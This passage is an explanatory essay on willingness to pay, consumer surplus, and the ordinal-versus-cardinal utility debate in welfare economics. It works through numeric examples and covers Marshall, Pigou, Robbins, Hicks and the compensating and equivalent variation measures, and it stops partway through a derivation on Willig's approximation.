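# Willingness to pay as a measure of value, and the critique of cardinal utility in welfare economics

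## What are willingness to pay, ordinal utility and cardinal utility?

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most money a person would give up to obtain a change, such as owning a coat or living on a quieter street. Economists use it to measure how much people benefit from markets and public policy. In a benefit-cost analysis, officials estimate what the people who gain from a project would pay for it, add the amounts, and compare the total with the costs. This practice is part of welfare economics, which studies whether one state of affairs is better for people than another.

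Critics object that such sums assume that satisfaction, or "utility", can be measured in amounts and compared between people, an idea most economists gave up in the first half of the twentieth century. Defenders reply that WTP doesn't require this assumption, since it records only what people would choose. Who is right depends on which part of the calculation is in dispute, and distinguishing the parts requires a few definitions.

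### Willingness to pay, willingness to accept and consumer surplus

Ana, Ben and Carl each want one unit of a good that sells for 3. Ana would pay up to 10, Ben up to 7 and Carl up to 4, so all three buy. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid for a good minus what they did pay. Ana's is 7, Ben's is 4 and Carl's is 1, for a total of 12. If the price rises to 5, Carl stops buying, Ana's surplus falls to 5 and Ben's falls to 2. The total is now 7, so an economist would put the buyers' loss at 5.

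The same arithmetic works for one person who buys several units. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (first published in 1890), described a man who would buy one pound of tea a year at 20 shillings a pound, a second if the price fell to 14, and further pounds at 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2. The price is 2 shillings, so he buys seven pounds. They are worth 59 shillings to him and he pays 14, so his surplus is 45. Marshall then extended the measure to the whole London tea market by adding up everyone's surplus, but only by neglecting, for the moment, that the same sum of money gives different people different amounts of pleasure.

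Short modern definitions no longer include that condition. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, which accompanies an introductory textbook, defines consumer surplus as the consumer's willingness to pay minus the price, "summed across all units sold". A student who learns this definition learns to measure one buyer's gain and add up different buyers' gains as if these were a single operation.

Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person would take to go without a change or to put up with a loss. It need not equal WTP, even for someone perfectly consistent. Suppose a collector has 100 in wealth, and owning a certain painting is always as good to her as having 25% more money. She would pay up to 20 for it, because 80 with the painting is as good to her as 100 without it (80 × 1.25 = 100). If she already owns the painting and has 100 besides, she would want at least 25 to part with it, because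 125 without it is as good to her as 100 with it. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but in the second she starts out better off. WTP also cannot exceed what a person has, while WTA has no such limit.

So the figure an analyst should use often depends on who has a right to what. If a factory pollutes a lake and the residents have no right to clean water, the analyst would naturally ask what they would pay to have it cleaned. If they do have that right, the analyst would ask what they would accept as compensation for living with the pollution, and that amount may be much larger.

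### Ordinal and cardinal utility

In its older sense, which Marshall used, "utility" means the satisfaction a person gets from something. In most modern economics, a utility function represents a person's preferences by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers. These numbers need not measure a feeling.

Suppose Ana prefers a holiday in the mountains to one at the lake, and prefers either to staying at home. The numbers 1, 4 and 6 represent that ranking. Many other sets of numbers also represent it, and the table shows two.

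| | Original numbers | Squared | Times 10, plus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Lake | 4 | 16 | 45 |
| Mountains | 6 | 36 | 65 |
| Gain from home to lake | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Gain from lake to mountains | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| First gain divided by second | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Squaring keeps the numbers in the same order because they are all positive. With negative numbers it might not. For example, −3 is less than 2, but its square, 9, is greater than 4. Squaring does change the ratio of the gains, and here it even reverses which gain is bigger. Multiplying every number by a constant and adding another constant changes the numbers but not that ratio.

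Ordinal utility numbers show only the order of a person's preferences. A utility function u can be replaced by φ(u), where φ is any increasing function, because the order stays the same. All three columns therefore carry the same information about Ana, and there is no fact about whether she gains more from the first step or the second. The differences between cardinal utility numbers also have meaning, so u can be replaced only by a·u + b, with a greater than zero, which changes only the zero and the unit. The first and last columns are then equivalent, the middle one is wrong, and Ana gains one and a half times as much from the first step as from the second.

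Temperature works the same way. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, so 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20 on either scale (36 degrees against 18 in Fahrenheit). But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is not twice 50. Likewise, with cardinal utility it is meaningful to say that one gain is twice as big as another, but not that someone is twice as happy.

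The economist David Friedman, in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, used this comparison to answer a critic who took the free choice of zero and unit as a sign that utility numbers do not reflect real quantities in the mind. Friedman replied that by the same reasoning physicists could not work with temperature. I think his reply answers the objection but does not establish that utility is cardinal.

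Physicists can use a thermometer to tell when two steps in temperature are equal. Comparing steps in utility requires an equivalent measure, and the usual candidate is a person's choices among gambles.

### Comparing one person with another

The concepts so far concern a single person. An interpersonal comparison is a judgement that one person's utility level, or gain in utility, is larger than another's. Writers often conflate interpersonal comparability with cardinality, but neither implies the other.

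The philosopher Christian List (2002) formally defines both kinds of comparison in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* A comparison of levels is a claim that one person, i, has no less utility in state x than another person, j, has in state y. A comparison of gains, which List calls a comparison of "units", is a claim that in moving from one state to another, i's gain or loss is λ times j's, where λ is a number. Either claim is meaningful only if its truth does not change under any relabelling the scale permits.

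Suppose a policy raises Ana's utility from 1 to 4 and lowers Ben's from 7 to 5. We could judge it by adding the utilities, as utilitarians do, or by looking only at whoever is worst off, a rule called maximin that resembles a principle of the philosopher John Rawls. With these numbers, the policy passes both tests. The table shows what happens when the numbers are relabelled in ways that different assumptions permit.

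| What one can compare across people | A permitted relabelling | Ana | Ben | Sum | Lowest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels and gains | None needed | 1 → 4 | 7 → 5 | 8 → 9 | 1 → 4 |
| Levels only | Square both people's numbers | 1 → 16 | 49 → 25 | 50 → 41 | 1 → 16 |
| Gains only | Add 100 to Ana's numbers | 101 → 104 | 7 → 5 | 108 → 109 | 7 → 5 |
| Nothing, though each person's utility is cardinal | Multiply Ben's numbers by 10, subtract 60 | 1 → 4 | 10 → −10 | 11 → −6 | 1 → −10 |

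If only levels are comparable, any rescaling must apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. Ana stays below Ben, so the maximin verdict stays the same, but the sum changes from a rise to a fall. If only gains are comparable, everyone shares a unit but may have a separate zero. The direction of change in the sum then stays the same, but the maximin verdict changes because Ben is now the worst off.

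The last row matters most for the dispute about WTP. Ana and Ben each have cardinal utility there, but nothing fixes the size of Ben's unit against Ana's, so neither test gives a stable answer. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can build a social ranking out of individual rankings while meeting a few mild conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this impossibility remains when utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, while comparability of levels or of gains is enough to escape it.

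*Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* challenges the second row. It argues that, under some very general conditions, anyone who can compare utility levels across people in general can also compare gains, so it is a mistake to think that maximin needs only ordinal utility. The argument does not affect the table's arithmetic, but it casts doubt on whether anyone could be in the position that row describes.

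### From money to welfare

The marginal utility of income is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of money. Most people find it obvious that marginal utility falls as income rises. Marshall adopted the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli's suggestion that, once a person has enough to live on, each equal percentage increase in income adds an equal amount of satisfaction. Ignoring subsistence needs, this means that adding 100 to an income of 10,000 brings as much satisfaction as adding 1,000 to an income of 100,000.

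This is a cardinal claim. If the collector's utility equals her wealth, multiplied by 1.25 when she has the painting, each extra unit of money adds the same amount of utility. Squaring these utilities makes each unit add more than the last, and taking their logarithms makes each add less. In all three cases she makes the same choices and would pay up to 20 for the painting.

Saying that money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one goes a step further, because it compares gains between people. Suppose Carl, who would pay 4 for the good in the first example, is poor, and one more unit of money brings him three times as much utility as it brings Ana. His 4 then represents as much utility as 12 would bring her, which is more than the 10 she would pay. Marshall thought this kind of correction would alter the whole character of an estimate that compared tea or salt with champagne or pineapples.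 But he thought the correction was usually small, because most economic events affect all classes in roughly equal proportions.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Each person's own ranking is enough to identify one, so looking only for Pareto improvements avoids comparing people. But few policies qualify. Even a cut in the price of the good from 3 to 2 helps Ana, Ben and Carl at the seller's expense. Judging such cases requires a social welfare function, a rule that ranks social states by how each person fares. The utilitarian sum and maximin are two such rules.

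Adding up WTP is a third way of judging them, and it takes three steps. The first is to express one person's gain in money, as when Ana's purchase is worth 7 more to her than the price. The second is to add these amounts across people, so that Ana's 7, Ben's 4 and Carl's 1 make 12. The third is to treat the total as a gain in welfare. Governments use such totals. The first general principle in the White House's *Circular A-94* (2023), on benefit-cost analysis, concerns discounted net benefits, which are benefits minus costs, with later years counting for less. In the small market above, the third step implies that a change which raised the total from 12 to 13, at no cost to anyone else, would make the buyers better off as a group, whether the extra 1 went to Ana or to Carl, and even if one of the buyers lost by it.

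## Why did economists stop treating utility as measurable?

Until the 1930s, most English economists thought their theory justified moving income from rich to poor. The more of a good a person has, the less an extra unit matters to them. If the same is true of income, an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one then raises total satisfaction, provided the transfer does not reduce production.

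The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who held that a richer person is happier than a poorer one, but by less than the difference in their wealth (Drakopoulos 1989, *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). Arthur Cecil Pigou, a Cambridge economist, gave the argument its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which considers a transfer from a richer man to a poorer one "of similar temperament". Pigou added that the gap in consumption matters more than the gap in income. Someone with twenty times the income of another might consume only five times as much.

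Suppose utility is the natural logarithm of income, which fits Bernoulli's suggestion that equal percentage increases in income add equal satisfaction. Ana has 10,000, Ben has 100,000, and the government moves 1,000 from Ben to Ana. Ana's utility rises by about 0.095 and Ben's falls by about 0.010, so the total rises by about 0.085. More generally, if two people share any utility function in which each extra unit of income adds less than the one before, a transfer from the richer to the poorer raises the total whenever it is smaller than the gap between their incomes.

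Diminishing marginal utility supports equal incomes only if people share the same utility function. Francis Edgeworth, who was closer to Bentham than Marshall was, believed that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others. According to Drakopoulos, this is the main reason Edgeworth accepted diminishing marginal utility but did not conclude that equal incomes would be best. Ackerman's *Utility and Welfare II* (1997) summarises the account of the "material welfare" school that Cooter and Rappoport gave in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?* (1984). Marshall, Pigou and their followers thought people similar enough in their basic needs that economists could compare the average satisfaction of large groups, such as the rich and the poor, without knowing whether one particular rich man enjoyed his dinner more than one particular poor man did.

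### Explaining demand with rankings alone

Around 1900, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found that people's rankings of the alternatives are enough to explain what they buy. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen developed this idea more fully in 1934.

Suppose Ana has 24 to spend on bread at 3 a loaf and cheese at 4 a piece. We represent her preferences by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of pieces of cheese. Her best basket is then four loaves and three pieces of cheese. The table shows her marginal utilities at that basket under three utility functions that rank all baskets in the same order.

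| | Loaves × pieces | Squared | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal utility of bread | 3 | 72 | 1/4 |
| Marginal utility of cheese | 4 | 96 | 1/3 |
| Bread divided by cheese | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| As she gets more bread, its marginal utility | stays the same | rises | falls |

Ana does best where the ratio of her marginal utilities equals the ratio of the prices, which is 3 to 4. Replacing u by φ(u) multiplies both marginal utilities by the same number, φ′(u), which cancels in their ratio. Her purchases are therefore the same in every column.

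The last row is not the same on all three scales. Whether bread has diminishing marginal utility depends on which numbers we pick, so nobody could confirm or refute it by watching Ana shop. We can still make claims about the rate at which she would trade one good for the other. With four loaves and three pieces of cheese, she would give up cheese for bread at a rate of three quarters of a piece per loaf. With six loaves and two pieces, a basket she likes equally well, the rate is only a third of a piece per loaf. This fall in the rate is the same on all three scales, and demand theory now uses it in place of diminishing marginal utility.

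This was real progress in the theory of demand, but it doesn't show that satisfaction has no size, or that its size is irrelevant to welfare. Judges can award the medals in a race knowing only the order in which the runners finish, but the runners still have times, and their times show whether the race was close. Ana's purchases would be the same whether or not her satisfactions have sizes, so her purchases are no evidence either way. Evidence for the sizes has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from her choices among gambles, and the success of demand theory without them is not enough to show that they don't exist.

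Pareto also made the separate claim that a sum of different people's satisfaction, which he called "ophelimity", has no meaning. He wrote of two people's ophelimities that "We can neither add them together nor compare them." Drakopoulos points out that Pareto nevertheless assumed the problem of comparison had been solved when he discussed how a collectivist society should distribute goods.

### Robbins on comparing people

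Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics made the objection to comparing utility between people famous in the English-speaking world. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) accepted that each person values further units of a good less, but denied that we can infer from this how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, since A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood wouldn't help either, because, as Robbins wrote, it "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction."

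Robbins then supposed that a visitor from another civilisation insisted that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins thought we could call this claim hateful but could not refute it. If Ben belonged to the favoured caste, the transfer of 1,000 would lower his utility by about 0.101 and raise Ana's by 0.095, so total utility would fall. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes none of his choices, so watching him would not show whether he gets ten times as much satisfaction.

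Robbins's objection to comparing utility between people doesn't depend on Pareto's result about demand, since it would stand even if each person's utility were cardinal. In a common but mistaken account, Robbins concluded that such comparisons are meaningless because utility is only ordinal. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* attributes this account to the philosopher Hilary Putnam as well, and corrects it by quoting a comment that Robbins published in 1938.

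In that comment Robbins described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations which do not treat people as equals are, in most cases, morally revolting. He did not object to economists recommending transfers, but he wanted them to state the assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, and to recognise that its justification is "more ethical than scientific". Murray Rothbard was much stricter, arguing in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that if even one person loses from a change, economists can say nothing about social utility. Robbins is partly to blame for the confusion about his position. The *Essay* states that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people", and a reader who stopped there could easily take him for a follower of Pareto.

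Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, separates two things that Robbins put outside science: comparisons of satisfaction between people, and judgements that a policy ought to pursue some end. Robbins argued that even if we could prove that a transfer raises total satisfaction, it would not follow that the government should make it.

Robbins applied the same reasoning to markets, where it bears directly on WTP. An economist may show that a competitive market meets people's demands as fully as their incomes and the available resources allow, but that alone does not make the result good. A wheat tariff makes consumers poorer, which is wasteful if the aim is to satisfy them. But if the aim is to secure food in case of war, Robbins said, that loss does not by itself make the tariff uneconomical. So the same rule prevents economists from deriving a case for redistribution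 from diminishing marginal utility or a case for free trade from consumer surplus.

### Hicks and the thermometers

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, shared Robbins's doubts about comparing different people's utility, but feared that if economists could say nothing about policy, the result might be the "euthanasia of our science". He thought that an economy is a mechanism for satisfying wants and that economists should be able to judge how well it works. But each person has separate wants, so he compared the task to taking a temperature with "an immense number of different thermometers, working on different principles".

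An investigator could disregard individuals' own satisfaction and apply a private standard of what is good for society, which Hicks thought was the method of a prophet or social reformer. Or the investigator could combine different people's satisfactions, as Marshall, Edgeworth and Pigou did. But this requires weights, even if everyone counts equally, and Hicks saw no relevant reason to choose one set of weights over another.

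Suppose a policy is worth 7 to Ana and costs Carl 4. With equal weights, the net gain is 3. If a unit of money means three times as much to Carl as to Ana, as in the earlier example, his loss counts as 12 and the net loss is 5. We can't determine from the WTP figures alone which weights to use.

Hicks added that Marshall and Pigou, when they calculated their totals, ignored the difference in the marginal utility of money between rich and poor, which their own principles required them to count. This is a fair description of the totals, but not of the theory. Marshall had acknowledged the difference and set it aside as usually unimportant, and Pigou's case for redistribution depends on it. According to Ackerman, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had already concluded that competition maximises the value of output, but that this maximises welfare only if money has the same marginal utility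 for everyone.

Hicks avoided the weighting problem by following Nicholas Kaldor, who proposed asking whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose.

### When cardinal utility got its modern meaning

Ivan Moscati (2012), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, shows that cardinal utility in the modern sense entered economics while economists were turning to utility as a ranking, not before, as the usual story has it. The founders of marginal utility theory in the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras, had a stricter idea of measurement. Moscati (2011), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, finds that to them measuring something meant finding how many times it contains a unit, as when we measure a length in metres. Such a scale has a true zero, so "twice as satisfied" makes sense.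 Modern cardinal utility is less strict because both the zero and the unit can be chosen freely.

The modern concept of cardinal utility grew out of Pareto's assumption that people can rank changes from one basket of goods to another, as well as the baskets themselves. A person could say, for instance, that going from A to B is a bigger improvement than going from B to C. The assumption attracted little attention until 1934, when the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that anyone who can rank changes has a utility function that is fixed except for its zero and unit. Allen, E. H. Phelps Brown and Paul Samuelson joined the debate that followed, and Moscati credits Samuelson with the leading part in defining and popularizing cardinal utility.

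In Ana's example, the numbers 1, 4 and 6 stood for holidays at home, at the lake and in the mountains. If she also tells us that the step from home to the lake is bigger than the step from the lake to the mountains, we can reject the squared numbers 1, 16 and 36, which make the first step smaller. But 1, 5 and 6 also fit what she has told us, and they make the first step four times the second instead of one and a half times, so with only three options, ranking the steps does not fix their ratio.

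Now suppose there are enough options that her utility takes every value in some range. For any two utility levels s and t in that range, some option has utility exactly halfway between them, so the step from s to the midpoint equals the step from the midpoint to t. A relabelling φ that preserves her ranking of steps must keep these two steps equal, so φ((s + t)/2) = (φ(s) + φ(t))/2. The only increasing functions with this property have the form φ(u) = a·u + b, with a greater than zero.

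Samuelson objected in 1938 that the rankings must also be consistent with one another. If the step from A to B equals the step from D to E, and the step from B to C equals the step from E to F, then the step from A to C must equal the step from D to F. Otherwise no set of numbers has differences that match the person's rankings. Franz Alt, a Viennese mathematician, had published a full set of conditions in 1936. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement*, a review of Moscati's later book, Lenfant says that others have underestimated Alt's contribution. Lenfant also doubts that changing ideas about measurement fully explain what happened to utility, and thinks that changing views of rational choice deserve more credit.

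Cardinal utility requires people to rank the differences between their options, as well as the options themselves. An ordinary purchase shows that Ana prefers one basket to another, but not whether she would gain more by moving from her second choice to her first than from her third to her second. The debate clarified this requirement but didn't settle whether people's judgements meet it.

### Pigou's reply

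In a late reply to his critics, *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, Pigou (1951) conceded that satisfactions are not measurable, but he meant measurement in the old sense, like that of length. He also held, quoting Bertrand Russell, that we can compare satisfactions, and the differences between them, without attaching numbers. Under Lange's argument, a person who has enough options and compares these differences consistently has cardinal utility in the modern sense. Pigou's concession therefore did not rule out cardinal utility in that sense.

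He conceded too much when he thought that without measurement we cannot even ask whether a 10% tax takes equal satisfaction from a man at different incomes. That question is about differences in satisfaction, which he had just said are comparable. On Bernoulli's rule, the tax does take equal satisfaction at different incomes. We need a true zero only to ask whether it takes an equal share of the man's total satisfaction.

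Pigou argued by analogy that satisfaction can be compared between people. Random groups from the same country are much alike, on average, in the features we can test, so they are probably much alike in those we can't. A given amount of goods will therefore probably bring similar satisfaction to representative citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds. He admitted that he could not prove this, but nobody can prove that other people have minds either. Demanding proof, he wrote, would wreck "the whole apparatus of practical thought".

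Pigou's reply gives good support to transfers across large income gaps but little to fine adjustments. On Bernoulli's rule, a small transfer from a richer person to a poorer one raises total utility unless the ratio of their capacities for satisfaction exceeds the ratio of their incomes. Ben's income of 100,000 is ten times Ana's 10,000, so his capacity would have to be more than ten times hers. Believing that, with no evidence except membership of a caste, is much less reasonable than believing that their capacities are roughly similar. Between incomes of 12,000 and 10,000, however, a difference in capacity of a little over 20% would reverse the result, and the analogy between Birmingham and Leeds is too loose to rule that out.

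The inference from similar bodies to similar satisfactions doesn't quite answer Robbins, who could reply that nobody has checked it in even a single case. Yet when giving advice, Robbins was willing to assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. The two men disagreed about whether this assumption is a probable fact or an ethical starting point, and it is hard to see what observation could settle the disagreement.

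Pigou also raised a difficulty for his own side. He imagined two students of identical temperament who make the same tour of Europe, a poor one staying in youth hostels and a rich one in luxury hotels. Each is used to his own standard, and Pigou saw no reason to think that the rich one enjoys himself more. The rich student would presumably pay far more for his trip than the poor one could. If Pigou is right, this difference in willingness to pay does not reflect a difference in satisfaction.

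### Whether the question changed

Pareto had made his case by the early 1900s, but for decades only a minority of economists accepted it. Then, in the 1930s, most of the profession accepted it within a few years. Ackerman thinks the speed of this change remains somewhat mysterious. The new philosophy of logical positivism treated value judgements as mere expressions of attitude, and behaviourist psychologists had stopped talking about mental states. Both made adding up satisfactions look unscientific. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls the application of these philosophical ideas to welfare "unreflective, and harmful". However, Scarantino finds that journals at the time gave Robbins's *Essay* largely negative reviews, many by economists who doubted that their subject could or should be free of values.

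Cooter and Rappoport argue that the ordinalists changed the questions economists ask rather than making progress on the old ones. Marshall and Pigou wanted to know whether the basic needs of large groups were being met, while the ordinalists wanted to explain choices and prices. The change explains why a success in demand theory could be mistaken for a refutation of Pigou. Their argument does not refute Robbins, who objected to the old question itself, as Pigou had asked it.

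Davis (1990), in *Cooter and Rappoport on the Normative*, accepts much of this but attributes the change to economists' having come to believe that ethical statements express feelings and can't be true or false, a view that philosophers had largely abandoned by the early 1950s. That belief probably explains why economists treated "value judgement" as a reason to drop a subject. It explains Robbins's position less well, since he thought that "ultimate standards of obligation" could justify equal treatment and only denied that economics could supply them.

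Davis also notes that the ordinalists kept an ethical premise of their own, that a person is better off in one situation than in another if and only if the person prefers it. People's purchases cannot verify that premise, but economists need it, or something close to it, to treat what someone would pay for a change as a measure of how much the change benefits them.

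## How is one person's gain expressed in money, and does that need cardinal utility?

If we accept that people are better off when they get what they prefer, we can measure a person's gain as the sum of money they would rank equally with it. The idea was first used to value roads and canals, before the dispute about utility began.

### Dupuit and Marshall

The French engineer Jules Dupuit wanted to know which public works were worth building. In *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844), he criticised colleagues who had valued France's roads at 500 million francs a year because people paid that much to use them. If better carriages halved the cost of transport, people would pay 250 million for the same services, and by that reasoning the roads would be half as useful. Dupuit compared these colleagues to a man who reaches up a wall in the dark, fails to touch the top, and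 concludes that the wall is two metres high. The amount people pay for a thing is only the minimum it is worth to them.

Dupuit proposed to measure a thing's utility by the largest sacrifice each consumer would make to get it. In one of his examples, a household in a hill town buys a daily supply of water by annual subscription. At 50 francs a hectolitre it takes one, at 30 it takes two, and so on until at 1 franc it takes a hundred, using the last of them to keep a fountain going. He valued each hectolitre separately, as Marshall later did with pounds of tea.

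Dupuit valued a canal by the same reasoning. Suppose it lowers the price of building stone in a town from 20 francs a ton to 15, and purchases rise from 10,000 tons a year to 30,000. The original 10,000 tons bring a gain of 5 francs each. The other 20,000 bring less, since nobody would buy them at 20. To measure the gain, Dupuit imagined taxing the stone one franc at a time and counting the tons buyers gave up at each increase. A ton given up when the tax reaches 2 francs is worth about 2 francs more to its buyer than the 15-franc price. His total was 96,000 francs. The usual method, which credited every ton with the difference between road and canal freight charges, gave 2,610,000.

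Dupuit knew that his measure did not capture how badly people need things. He wrote that it would be hard to say who is hungrier, a rich man who would give a million for a kilogram of bread or a poor man who has nothing to offer and would risk his life for it. "Political economy," he wrote, "only bakes bread for those who can buy it." This problem concerns comparisons between people, but the measure has another problem even when there is only one buyer.

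Dupuit added up what the household would pay for each hectolitre as though paying 50 francs for the first made no difference to what it could afford for the hundredth. Marshall noticed that the more a person spends on one thing, the more each remaining unit of money matters to them. He left this out, in effect treating the marginal utility of money as constant, because he thought that including it would complicate the argument and would noticeably change the answer in very few practical cases. He allowed for exceptions, such as poor families who have so much less left to spend when the price of bread rises that they give up meat and buy more bread than before.

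An example shows how much this can matter. Ana has the same tastes for bread and cheese as before, now represented by the square root of the product of loaves and pieces of cheese. She has 100 to spend, and cheese costs 1 per piece. With these tastes she always spends half her money on each good, so she buys 50/p loaves when bread costs p. When the price of bread falls from 4 to 1, she goes from buying 12.5 loaves to buying 50.

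If we lower the price in very small steps and value each extra loaf at the highest price at which Ana would buy it, her gain is the area to the left of her demand curve between the two prices. That area is 50 × ln(4/1), or 69.3, but Ana would not pay that much for the cheaper bread.

Lozada (2020), in *Consumer Surplus, the Coase Theorem*, works through a smaller version of the same example and finds where the reasoning goes wrong. In our numbers, suppose a seller charges Ana 4 each for her first 12.5 loaves and then offers her more at 3. Her demand curve shows 16.7 loaves at a price of 3, but that is what she would buy if every loaf cost 3, and she has already spent 50. With the 50 she has left, she buys only 2.1 more, for a total of 14.6. Her purchases fall further below the demand curve at each lower price, so the area beside the curve overstates what the seller could get from her. At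 a price of 0.1 the area is 184, nearly twice her income.

Suppose the logarithm of our utility numbers is the true scale of Ana's satisfaction. One more unit of money then adds about 0.01 to her satisfaction when her income is 100, whatever bread costs. The price cut adds 0.693, and dividing this by 0.01 gives 69.3, which is the area. So if satisfaction follows this scale, Marshall's measure is her gain in satisfaction, converted into money at the rate that holds at her present income. The assumption about the scale is cardinal, and her purchases give no evidence for it. The amount she would pay for the price cut differs from the area, because each unit of money she gives up makes the next one matter more to her.

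### Hicks's two measures

Hicks replaced the area under the demand curve with two measures that do not require money to have a constant marginal utility. Compensating variation (CV) is the amount of money that would have to be taken from a person after a change to return them to their original level of satisfaction. Equivalent variation (EV) is the amount that would be as good for the person as the change if they received it instead.

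After the price of bread falls to 1, we could take 50 from Ana and leave her as well off as before. With the remaining 50 she would buy 25 loaves and 25 pieces of cheese, and √(25 × 25) = 25, the same as √(12.5 × 50) at the old price. So her CV is 50. If the price stayed at 4 instead, she would need 100 more to be as well off as she is at the new price. With 200 she would buy 25 loaves and 100 pieces of cheese, and √(25 × 100) = 50, the same as √(50 × 50) at the new price. So her EV is 100.

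We can calculate both from the expenditure function e(p, u), the least income that reaches utility u at prices p. With an income of m, Ana buys m/(2p) loaves and m/2 pieces of cheese, which gives her a utility of m/(2√p). Turning this round, she needs e(p, u) = 2u√p. If p0 and u0 are the price and her utility before the change, and p1 and u1 are the price and her utility after it, then:

CV = e(p1, u1) − e(p1, u0) = 100 − 50 = 50

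EV = e(p0, u1) − e(p0, u0) = 200 − 100 = 100

The two formulas compare the same pair of utility levels and differ only in the prices they use to convert the difference into money. For an improvement, CV is the person's WTP and EV is her WTA. For a change for the worse, EV is her WTP and CV is her WTA. If bread went back up from 1 to 4, Ana would pay at most 50 to prevent it and would need 100 to put up with it. As with the collector and her painting, Ana's tastes are the same in both cases. However, surveys and experiments often find gaps between WTP and WTA that are larger than income can explain.

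The gap between the two figures can change a decision. Suppose it costs 75 to supply Ana with bread at 1 instead of 4. If she now pays 4, she would not pay 75 for the lower price, but if she already pays 1, she would not accept 75 to go back to the higher one. Lozada concludes from a similar case that even one person's gain has no unique value in money, and that whether a change is worth making can depend on the starting point. The choice between the two figures isn't arbitrary, though, because it usually depends on what the person is entitled to, as it did for the residents by the polluted lake.

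### Why one person's measure needs only a ranking

Neither CV nor EV depends on the numbers we chose for Ana's utility. Let φ be any increasing function, and replace u by φ(u). A basket reaches at least φ(25) on the new scale exactly when it reached at least 25 on the old one, so the cheapest such basket and its cost stay the same. If E is the expenditure function for the new numbers, then E(p, φ(u)) = e(p, u). CV and EV are differences between values of e, so they don't change either.

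The table shows this for three scales, and adds a smaller price cut, from 4 to 16/9 (about 1.78), whose EV is 50.

| | √(loaves × pieces) | Squared | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility when bread costs 4 | 25 | 625 | 3.22 |
| Utility when bread costs 16/9 | 37.5 | 1,406 | 3.62 |
| Utility when bread costs 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 3.91 |
| Utility gain, smaller cut | 12.5 | 781 | 0.41 |
| Utility gain, larger cut | 25 | 1,875 | 0.69 |
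| Larger gain divided by smaller | 2 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| EV of the two cuts | 50 and 100 | 50 and 100 | 50 and 100 |
| CV of the two cuts | 33.3 and 50 | 33.3 and 50 | 33.3 and 50 |

So measuring one person's gain by WTP does not require cardinal utility. Ana's CV and EV follow from the prices and her ranking of baskets, and they depend on nothing else about her mind.

The larger cut has twice the EV of the smaller one, but this doesn't show that it does her twice as much good. As with her holidays, the ratio of the benefits depends on which scale we pick. Even the money measures give different ratios, since the larger cut has only one and a half times the CV of the smaller.

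The money figures can themselves serve as a utility scale, which economists call money-metric utility. It is the income a person would need at fixed reference prices to be as well off as now. If we use the old prices as the reference, Ana's money-metric utility is 100 before any price cut, 150 after the smaller one and 200 after the larger. These are valid utility numbers because they put her options in the right order. But treating their differences as amounts of satisfaction requires assuming that each extra unit of income at the old prices adds the same amount of satisfaction. This contradicts Bernoulli's rule and most people's experience of money, and nothing in Ana's purchases supports it.

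If we calculate EV at the same base prices for every option, it equals money-metric utility minus a constant, so the person always prefers the option with the higher EV. CV can rank options wrongly because it values each option at that option's own prices. Suppose Ana can have either a cut in the price of bread from 4 to 1 or a gift of 60 with bread still at 4. The CV is 60 for the gift and 50 for the price cut, but Ana prefers the price cut. With the gift she has 160 to spend and buys 20 loaves and 80 pieces of cheese, which gives her a utility of 40, while the price cut gives her 50. The EVs rank the options correctly, at 60 for the gift and 100 for the price cut.

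Compensating variation (CV) is reliable for comparing a single change with the status quo, since it is positive exactly when the person prefers the change. But an analyst who calculates the CV of five projects and picks the highest may pick one that the only person affected likes less than another of the five.

### When the area under the demand curve is close enough

Economists kept using Marshall's area, partly because they can calculate it from a demand curve alone. In 1976 Robert Willig defended the practice in *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology* by putting limits on the error. *Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure* summarizes his finding that the percentage error is small if either the price change or the income elasticity of demand is small. Income elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1%.

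Ana's example shows where the limits come from. Her income elasticity is 1, because she always spends half her income on bread. With A for the area and m for her income, the exact figures are:

CV = m(1 − e^(−A/m)) and EV = m(e^(A/m) − 1)

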